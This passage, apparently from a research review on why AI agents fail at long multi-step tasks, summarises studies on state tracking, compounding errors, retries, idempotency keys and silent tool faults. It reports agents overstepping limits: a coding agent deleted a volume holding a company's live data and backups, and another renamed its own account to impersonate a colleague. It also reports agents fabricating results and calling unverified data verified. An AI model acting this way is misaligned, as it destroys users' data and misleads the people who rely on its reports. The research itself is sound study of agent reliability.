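The gap was largest on tasks in which a tool works only in certain states. Sending a message, for example, requires a mobile connection, and the device can't turn that connection on while it is in low-battery mode. With gpt-oss-20b, the system scored 98.4 out of 100 on these tasks when the search program chose the order, and 70.7 when the language model did. Only 17% of turns in this group ended with an invalid plan. Shrestha and colleagues trace much of the gap to plans that passed the check but contained extra or misordered steps that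 changed the device's settings. Such plans can pass because the check covers only the listed facts and goals, which a needless change to a setting may not violate.

They also tested how much it helps to write the rules down, again with gpt-oss-20b. On the same group of tasks, an ordinary agent scored 62.8 when it discovered the dependencies by trial and error and 79.6 when the researchers added the rules to its prompt as plain sentences. Missing information therefore accounted for a good part of the problem, but the agent with the rules still scored 18.8 points below the full system. The full system also has other checks that the ordinary agent lacks, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the search program.

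Another comparison by Shrestha and colleagues isolates the effect of removing facts, which causes the trouble in the Sussman anomaly. They tried a simpler ordering program that used the facts each action adds but ignored the facts it removes, which is like planning with add(a) but without del(a). It scored 8.9 points lower than the full search on the tasks that depend on the device's state (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 14.5). On the benchmarks where no listed action removed a fact, the two programs did about equally well.

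### How often models lose track of the state

If plans failed mainly because models lose track of the state, that should be the most common error. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in answers to 467 written planning problems, which included planning hiring, grouping students and distributing electricity. Another language model graded each answer against a checklist.

The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met 92% of the checklist items on average but got the whole plan right in only 63% of the problems. Its failed plans were therefore typically mostly correct, so a reviewer who checks only a few items could miss the errors.

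Among GPT-5.4's failures, 11.3% were mainly state-tracking errors, in which the model failed to preserve or update an evolving solution. That was the highest share among the 11 models compared, and the lowest was 5.3%. Wrong calculations and assignments were far more common, making up 61% to 84% of failures.

The ranking is misleading as a measure of skill because the strongest model also had the fewest failures. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives a fairer comparison. State tracking was the main error in roughly 4% of all problems for GPT-5.4 and about 6% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B got nearly 100% of problems at least partly wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.4, so state-tracking errors appear to shrink more slowly than other errors. This calculation is rough because Zhao and colleagues excluded blank answers and refusals from their counts of error types.

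Each failed plan also received only one label. If a model assigns two jobs to one machine because it failed to track the first assignment, the label could reasonably be either "wrong assignment" or "state tracking". Most of these problems ask for a schedule or an allocation, where nothing in the world changes while the model writes the answer. The count shows that bad arithmetic and bad assignments spoil many plans, but it is weak evidence about agents whose actions change a live system.

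### What accounts for the different results

Performance depends heavily on the strength of the model, which several studies tested by giving different models the same tasks. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In the October 2026 preprint, average offline success ranged from 17% to 61% across the four models, but only from 28% to 48% across the six ways of prompting. The reason some models are stronger is less clear. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause of its higher score, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in many other ways.

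None of these studies gave the strongest models the step-by-step test, so the gap between planning and acting may be a weakness of older models that has since disappeared. It could also persist if it comes from the way agents choose one action at a time. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 50 tasks in both modes would be inexpensive and would do much to settle the question.

It also matters whether the effects are written down. In a direct test, Shrestha and colleagues found that writing down the rules closed about half the gap, although they used only one small model and one set of tasks. The other results all concern models that had the rules from the start or could request them. In ordinary operations, a planner has to discover many effects from documentation, experiments or accidents. A high score on fully described tasks shows that a model can reason from a list of effects, but not that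 it would detect a missing entry.

The value of looking before acting remains mostly untested. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured how rarely agents requested the state, but they didn't compare agents that had to request it with agents that could choose whether to. Their tasks may also understate the importance of looking, because everything in them was predictable and fully described, so a careful planner could have succeeded without it. When a description is incomplete or wrong, the agent has to look at the system, because reasoning more carefully from the description won't reveal the error.

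### The PocketOS deletion

An accident at the software company PocketOS in April 2026 shows what can happen when a model misses a large effect. A coding agent was working on a problem in the company's test environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It deleted a storage volume, apparently assuming that the volume belonged only to that environment. The volume held both the company's live data and the backups.

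As with the backup in the database move, the agent was apparently working from a description that left out what else the deletion would destroy. A validator or a person relying on that description would have approved the step, and a stronger planner could have reasoned from it without error and still deleted the volume. The useful precaution was to find out what else used the volume and where the backups were.

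The company's founder at first said the live data and its recent backups were gone, but the hosting company later recovered the data. Neither the agent nor the founder could have counted on that recovery when the command ran.

The most widely quoted part of the story is the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a user demanding an explanation, and an admission of guilt was a likely reply whatever had actually happened. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues scored only the plans and actions because, as they point out, a model's stated reasons need not match the computation behind its answer. Agents can also be wrong about the results of their actions. For example, Gemini CLI apologised for an "irreversible" loss of files that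 later turned up.

The main evidence that the agent assumed the volume was limited to the test environment is this confession. The deletion would look the same if the model had inferred the volume's scope from a name or had never considered scope at all. A clearer name might prevent the first mistake but would not prevent the second. A log of the agent's commands can show whether it checked the volume's contents before deleting it, but if it didn't, the log can't show why.

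## How an early error spreads to later steps

A missed effect often causes damage later in the plan. In the database move, for example, the incomplete copy does no harm until the agent switches the traffic. A longer plan gives an agent more chances to make a first mistake and more later steps that can build on it.

### The compounding formula

The simplest model of a long plan assumes that each of n steps succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ruins the plan. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

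P = pⁿ

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 steps out of 100 right would complete a five-step database move 95% of the time, but a 100-step plan only 37% of the time.

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they correct their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the chance of success rises to (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ. With p at 99% and half of the errors repaired, a 100-step plan succeeds 61% of the time.

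It can also be too optimistic, because steps aren't independent. An agent that is wrong about which folder it is in will probably get the next several commands wrong too. Language models may also perform worse when they can see their own earlier mistakes. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into a model's history. Success fell, and larger models had the same problem, according to *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). A developer who measures p by testing single steps from a correct starting point will therefore overestimate how well the agent does after an error.

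### Testing a constant rate of failure

The formula is hard to test directly, because the number of steps in a task depends on who divides it up. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it, rather than how long the agent runs. He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of that time, if it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is its half-life.

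Ord's data came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks. METR reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it predicts that the model will succeed half the time, and a shorter 80% horizon. Under a constant hazard, the ratio between the two is the same for every agent, whatever its half-life:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later models are further away:

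| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 32 min | 2 h 53 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first measurement) | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over 1 h | 11 h 59 min | about 0.1 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a METR statement reposted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes instead of 27. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-measured its 50% horizon at 320 minutes, using more tasks. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is an inference from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which describes an adjustment that "almost doubles" that horizon to over two hours.

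The ratio is also sensitive to that adjustment. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve that METR fits to the results. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 and the ratio rose above 0.2. Results for Claude Mythos Preview, the newest entry in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, won't resolve this uncertainty. When METR added the model in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

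A low ratio could mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that adds a parameter, k, which is below 1 if the hazard falls and above 1 if it rises. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He was puzzled, however, that Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48, while Hamilton's fit gave it a k similar to that of other models.

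Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if the hazard stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the harder half of its tasks and 20 hours on the easier half. Its 80% horizon is then about 21 minutes and its 50% horizon about 118 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The agent fails most of the harder tasks that take more than an hour or two, so its successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

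Models' success rates vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If it had had a 50% chance on every attempt, it would have solved only about one task in 64 six times out of six. A commenter on LessWrong reported that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, many of which were in cybersecurity, but half of those lasting four to 16 hours.

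In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish between these explanations. For METR's type of curve, any ratio of 0.25 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from tasks on which the hazard rises.

Running the same task repeatedly is a better test of whether the hazard is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long, even if tasks vary in difficulty. If the hazard falls during a task, a single task with the same chance of success would be more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it would be less than twice as long.

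Zhao's main analyses of METR's data found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of easy and difficult tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even a rising hazard wouldn't prove that errors lead to more errors, because tasks may get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

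A single constant hazard for all tasks therefore describes recent models poorly, but nobody has shown how the risk changes within a single task. METR's scores record only whether a run succeeded, so researchers have to read the runs to find out where they went wrong.

### When errors enter and when they become visible

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, did this for 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The runs covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and human annotators reviewed them and made the final decisions.

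The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared only around step 16. In the median case, the run reached the point from which the agent never recovered just one step after the decisive error.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a folder that held a code repository. At step 2 its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent took the lack of output as success and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository and received the message "not a git repository".

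Many runs succeeded despite errors, which the compounding formula does not account for. Only 29% of the 610 successful runs, or about 177, were free of observable errors. If every error had been fatal, the agents would have succeeded in about 10% of all runs instead of 34%.

Successful agents also responded to warning signs more often. Error signals appeared in nearly three-quarters of both successful and failed runs. Among the runs with signals, agents responded to at least one before it was too late in 92% of successes and 37% of failures. This comparison is partly circular, since responding to an error is often how a run becomes a success. Still, it suggests that agents often fail despite receiving a usable warning.

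These failures were also hard to detect from outside. The researchers had another model read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already beyond recovery. It detected 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 29% when also given the requirements. It almost never flagged runs before they became unrecoverable.

### The Villanova study

Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University looked more closely at what agents do with evidence of their errors. Their November 2026 preprint, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, opens with a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server.

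The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for the person with that name. It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex, and for the next 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Waiting would have been sensible if the agent had asked the right person.

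This run only illustrates the problem and isn't part of the study's sample of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks in the sample were research questions. For each run, the study identified the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for anything that contradicted it before the run ended.

In the 88 runs for which the study could compare positions, errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs:

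| Finding | Runs |
|---|---|
| Contradicting evidence appeared before the failure | 68 (72%) |
| An agent had that evidence but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on the evidence | 7 |
| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 (31%) |
| A response fully removed the error from the system's state | 0 |

The agents ignored the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs that contained it (88%). In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the contradicting evidence appeared before the error.

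The agent responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and four of these responses removed part of the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. For a similar reason, restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

These findings need two large qualifications. First, a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no person checked a sample of its work. The 88 runs already had human labels, and the step Claude chose was within one step of the human's choice in 59% of them, although the two were answering slightly different questions. These labels are only a partial check because they show roughly where an error occurred, not whether an agent overlooked evidence against it.

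Second, the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed an error and fully removed it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. The complete absence of effective responses is therefore roughly what we should expect even if agents can recover. *Failure as a Process* included successful runs and found that 71% of them had recovered from an error.

Some of the failures also had an outside cause. In 55% of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced, usually after the model provider's content filter stopped the run. Those agents might have corrected themselves if the runs had continued.

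The annotating model also labeled each error with the safeguards that could have caught it. It listed an independent judge reading the overlooked evidence for 70 of the 95 errors, and human review for 31. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so these estimates are untested.

### Cleaning an agent's history

Before choosing its next action, an agent's model reads a history of earlier actions and results. If seeing old mistakes makes the model perform worse, removing them from the history could help, but they may be the only evidence it has that a mistake changed something in the agent's environment. Agent software already rewrites histories when they become too long or when one agent hands a task to another.

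Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with tasks in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or a venue in each square. They froze 319 attempts just after an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from exact copies of each situation, which all still had the wrong value in the grid and differed only in the history. The researchers scored the share of the next two or three unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

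| History the model received | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a note identifying the error and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The models did 6.4 percentage points worse with the rewritten history than with the original (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 8.9), even though the rewritten one contained the right answer. One explanation is that the models didn't go back to the square because the rewritten history marked it as finished. This can't fully explain the loss, because about two-thirds of it came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

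The truthful note is harder to use in practice because somebody must already know the right value. The note and the rewritten history also differed in ways other than honesty. For example, the note came from the user and implied that work remained, while the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own completed action.

A second experiment varied the world as well as the history. The researchers froze 65 tasks, set in simulated everyday apps, at the moment an agent had changed a database. They either kept the change or reversed it, and the history contained a message that the change had either succeeded or failed. The same two models then tried to finish the task, in 1,040 attempts altogether:

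| | History records success | History records failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change present in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
| Change absent from the database | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Applying the formula for interactions between two actions, with task success in place of harm, gives an interaction of 48.9 − 38.5 − 28.5 + 45.4 = 27.3 percentage points. A record of success raised task success when it was true and lowered it when it was false. The researchers repeated the test with six more models, and the interaction was clearly positive in six of the eight overall.

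Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returned. In the tasks where the original step had added a record to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of attempts after reading the false failure message, compared with 4% after reading the accurate success message.

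## When a step fails and the agent cannot tell what happened

The false failure message in that last experiment was deliberate, but ordinary networks create the same situation by accident. A change takes effect, but the agent receives an error or no reply and has to decide whether to try again.

### Why silence is ambiguous

When a program calls a function on the same computer, the call normally returns a result or the whole program stops, but when it calls another computer, one side can fail while the other keeps working (partial failure). Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* that programmers therefore can't treat remote calls like local ones. They also listed differences in speed and memory access, which clever software might in principle hide. But hiding partial failure doesn't even seem logically possible, according to *Partial Failure and Concurrency*,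 a reprint of part of their paper in The Jini Specifications.

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200, and the agent's software stops waiting after 30 seconds and reports a *timeout*. The agent receives the same timeout whether the request never arrived, the service is still working on it, or the charge went through and only the reply went missing, which is called a *lost acknowledgement*.

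### Five points of failure

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for how agents recover from faults, distinguishes five points at which a step can fail. The database move has an example of each. The "router" here is the software that directs the shop's traffic to one of the two servers.

| Point of failure | Example | If the agent repeats the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | The command to switch traffic never reaches the router | The switch happens as planned |
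| During the change | The copy stops nine-tenths of the way through | The tool may add the same records twice, or stop at the first one that already exists |
| After the change, before confirmation | The router switches the traffic, but its reply gets lost | Nothing changes, because the traffic already goes to the new server |
| After confirmation, before the agent records it | The copy finishes and the agent receives the confirmation, but its program crashes before saving it | The agent copies everything again |
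| During compensation | The new server is too slow, so the agent starts switching traffic back, and half of the shop's programs stay on the new server | The remaining programs switch back, but the old server lacks the orders that customers placed on the new one |

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge.

Repeating the switch is harmless in itself. It is more dangerous for the agent to conclude from the missing reply that the shop still uses the old server. If it then restarts from the copy step, it may overwrite new orders with old records.

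### Retries and idempotency keys

An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. In planning notation, γ(γ(s, a), a) = γ(s, a). "Send all traffic to the new server" is idempotent, and "charge the customer $1,200" is not.

The simplest version of that notation can't represent a double charge. If an action only removes and adds facts, doing it twice gives the same list of facts as doing it once. A validator would miss the second charge unless the description included a quantity, such as the customer's balance.

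The standard protection for actions like charges is an *idempotency key*, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the original result and doesn't act again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each choice leads to after a timeout. Applied to the charge, their table looks like this:

| What the agent does | The request never ran | It is still running | It has finished |
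|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the same key | 1 charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| Retries with a different key or none | 1 charge | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Gives up | No charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |

Only a retry with the original key gives the right result in every column.

However, keys expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard for them lets each service set how long it stores keys but gives callers no way to check that their retries fit within that time. If a service stores keys for 24 hours, an agent that waits over a weekend for somebody's approval before retrying could charge the customer again.

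A language model can also make the key ineffective by rewording its request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that software calculates from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time slot. A conventional program resends the same request, but a language model may reword it, changing "Renewal for March" to "March renewal". If the software recalculates the key from the new wording, the service treats the retry as a new charge. Even an identical request gets a different key if the retry falls in the next time slot.

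*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes one remedy, which is to calculate the key only from chosen fields. If those fields are the customer number and the invoice number, the wording no longer affects the key. But a poor choice of fields causes the opposite error, blocking a request that isn't a duplicate. If the key depends only on the customer and the amount, and someone deliberately makes the same donation twice in a day, the second donation never goes through.

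The best evidence on how agents use keys comes from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which tested models on simulated services. In one part of the study, every service accepted keys, and Li looked at 490 retries that agents made while the original request was still running. In 432 of them, the agent reused its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In the other two, the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both produced duplicates. Leaving out the key at the start was much more common than changing it later. The agents chose these keys themselves, though, so the result doesn't show how often rewording would change a key that software calculates from the content.

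A misleading label on another key can keep some models from retrying with the valid one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, a timeout, the valid key and a second key that didn't belong to the request. Luna retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose the valid key every time.

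The interface also may not require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined ACP, a payment protocol that requires a key from programs that use its ordinary web interface. In its version for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the key is optional.

### UndoBench

Sah and colleagues measured how much damage a lost acknowledgement does. Their main study used 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription, sending a wire transfer and changing a database's structure. Each of its 2,880 trials ran a task twice from the same starting conditions. One run had no fault. In the other, a change took effect but the agent never received the acknowledgement.

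The agents completed the task in 83.5% of the runs without a fault. The main measure of recovery counts only those 2,406 trials, so that it doesn't penalise an agent for a task it couldn't do anyway:

recovery rate = trials that succeed both with and without the fault / trials that succeed without it

This came to 1,124 / 2,406, or 46.7%. A run that left a duplicate, such as a second charge, didn't count as a success.

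The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, both very small by current standards. However, they had little influence on the most important decision, how to recover from a failed call, because the three recovery methods the researchers compared were built into the software around the model. Under "plain retry", this software repeated a failed call up to three times after any error.

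| Recovery method | Recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Retry with a local log of the agent's actions | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The 53.3% therefore describes a rule for retrying, not a model's judgement. This average also depends heavily on which services the tasks used. Five of the tasks used services with no protection against repeats, and plain retry caused a duplicate in all 400 of those trials. Three others used services with built-in protection, such as a database that refuses to make the same change twice, and had no duplicates.

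The local log made little difference because it contains only what the agent sent and received, which isn't enough to determine what happened.

Keys raised the recovery rate by 10.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0 to 24.2. The software attached a key to every change, but only three of the 12 services honoured keys, and in one of those three tasks plain retry already recovered every time. Of the 86 additional recoveries, 76 came from the subscription and wire transfer tasks. The other ten came from a database task where the database itself blocked the repeat, so the keys may not have caused those recoveries. Sah and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 12 tasks at random from the original 12, with repeats allowed. The estimated gain nearly disappears in sets without the two payment tasks. Running each task more often wouldn't narrow the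 interval much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

The researchers then repeated the study with two newer commercial models:

| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery rate with plain retry | Trials with a duplicate under plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 51.3% |

These recovery rates are about half those of the Llama models, but with 12 tasks their intervals are also very wide (3% to 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash), so newer models may not be worse at recovering. The results do show that a better model can't compensate for software that automatically repeats a completed payment.

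Keys again helped only moderately, raising the two models' combined recovery rate from 21.5% to 33.2%. When the researchers made all 12 services honour keys, the rate rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. In most of the 21 remaining failures, the model's provider returned an empty or invalid response before the agent had called any tool. The weak result for keys in the main comparison was therefore mostly due to services that ignored them.

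The timing of the fault also matters a great deal. Sah and colleagues tested the first three of their five points of failure on four tasks, each of which needs several changes to fit together. For this they added a method that looks up the current state before retrying. The table gives recovery rates for the two commercial models combined:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
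|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Keys don't help with an interrupted change because each key protects a single call, and these tasks depend on several. Checking worked in only one of the four tasks, which was to start a new version of an online service and move traffic to it. The check showed that the new version already existed, so the software skipped that part and the agent moved the traffic. In a file storage task, the half-finished upload didn't appear in an ordinary lookup, so the software uploaded the file again. In another task, the check couldn't remove a lock file that the interrupted command had left behind. An interrupted database copy could cause either problem.

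The lost-acknowledgement test also favours caution too much, because the change has always gone through in these trials and a method that never retries will do well. In one set of trials, the checking method had a perfect recovery rate on seven tasks where it couldn't look anything up and left the change alone. If the original request had failed, not retrying would have left the customer without a renewal.

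### When the model decides whether to retry

Li's study avoids this problem by including matched cases in which the request failed, went through or was still running when the timeout arrived. The model also decides what to do next. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. For the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of runs with a duplicate depended almost entirely on the kind of fault:

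| What happened | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The change went through and the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The change went through but the service reported an internal error | 8% |
| The request was still running when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strong models nearly always checked whether the change had happened before repeating it. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of the runs where a reply was lost.

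This seems to conflict with UndoBench, where more than half the trials under plain retry ended in duplicates after a lost reply. The results probably differ because of whether the software or the model decides to retry. Li also tested software that retries automatically before the model learns of the error, and about half of the runs with a fault then had duplicates, even with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When these models decided for themselves whether to retry, the rates were 20% and 23%.

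The instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 58% to 71% for requests still running. For faults that a check could resolve, it rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models.

Checking doesn't work while a request is still running, because there is nothing to find yet. Li proves that an agent cannot solve this problem without further information. Suppose a request times out at time 0, and a completed change takes λ seconds to appear in a lookup. The request may have failed for good, or it may still take effect after δ seconds. Every lookup gives the same answer in both cases until time δ + λ. An agent that always finishes the job in the first case must send the request again by some time T. If δ is greater than T, the agent has the same information in both cases until then,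 so it also resends the request in the second case, and the change happens twice.

If the agent knows that no request takes longer than Δ seconds, it can avoid this problem by waiting Δ + λ seconds before it checks. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service supported keys and software attached them, duplicates fell to 6%, and the average run took a minute and a half.

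The agents didn't use waiting well on their own. In 123 runs with a request still in progress, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and all 123 produced duplicates. Nearly all of these agents had waited for the service's documented lookup delay, which doesn't indicate how long the request itself would take.

Agents did better when they had no way to check. The six strongest models caused duplicates in 13% of runs when the service offered no lookup, compared with about 30% when it did. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the answer. When they had a lookup, they trusted its result, even though it couldn't show the pending request. An operator in a real company might have only the same lookup.

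### Failures that return no error

After a timeout, the agent knows that something may be wrong, but a silent failure gives no such signal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the two directly in 1,920 trials, using 24 tasks in simulated file systems, travel bookings and other environments. The trials covered six models, with two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, one trained or set to reason at length and one not.

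In most trials, one tool call went wrong partway through. Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input) were loud, meaning they returned an error. The silent fault returned a correctly formatted result with wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

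| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Loud | 91.3% |
| Silent | 58.8% |
| None | 26.8% |

The three loud faults had almost identical rates. The 58.8% probably overstates how often agents detected the silent fault, because they also reported problems in about a quarter of the cases where nothing was wrong. If they raise false alarms equally often when there is a fault, they detected about 44% of the silent faults. The measure can also understate detection, because an agent may notice a problem without mentioning it.

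Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but detection hardly changed. An agent can compare a result with its expectations only if it has specific ones, such as that a fuel level can't exceed the tank's capacity.

The silent fault had no clear effect on whether the task ended in the right state, but the study could detect only large effects because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time. A wrong value may also affect what the agent tells its user without changing anything in the environment, and a check of the final state would miss this.

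### Fabricated answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what agents report after such failures. They tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files and databases, introducing nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. A model not under test compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as *fabricated* if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an *honest failure* if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

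DeepSeek-V4 gave correct answers in 68% of runs and fabricated ones in 6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct nearly as often (63%) but fabricated in 19%. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was correct in 19% and fabricated in 26%. The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the model did:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
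| Incomplete data with no error | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Corrupted data | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Login required | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The agent invented nothing and its arithmetic was right, but it wrongly assumed that the table was complete. Kaynar and colleagues call it *silent ingestion* when an agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives it and bases its answer on that data.

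One experiment tested whether the content of a tool's response causes agents to fabricate answers. The task and the point of failure stayed the same, and only the tool's response changed. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result and 16% when it reported that the data was unavailable. This is good evidence that plausible data is itself a cause of fabrication.

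It also explains why some remedies miss the worst cases. An instruction never to make up values lowered fabrication from 17% to 14% overall, but didn't lower it for incomplete data. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent lowered it from 17% to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% for incomplete data. The monitor started checking each step only after an error appeared, and its final check compared the answer with the data the agent had received, so a total calculated from half a table would pass. Catching that mistake requires an independent fact, such as the number of rows the table should have. In the database move, the agent could count the records on the old server and compare the total with the new one before switching traffic.

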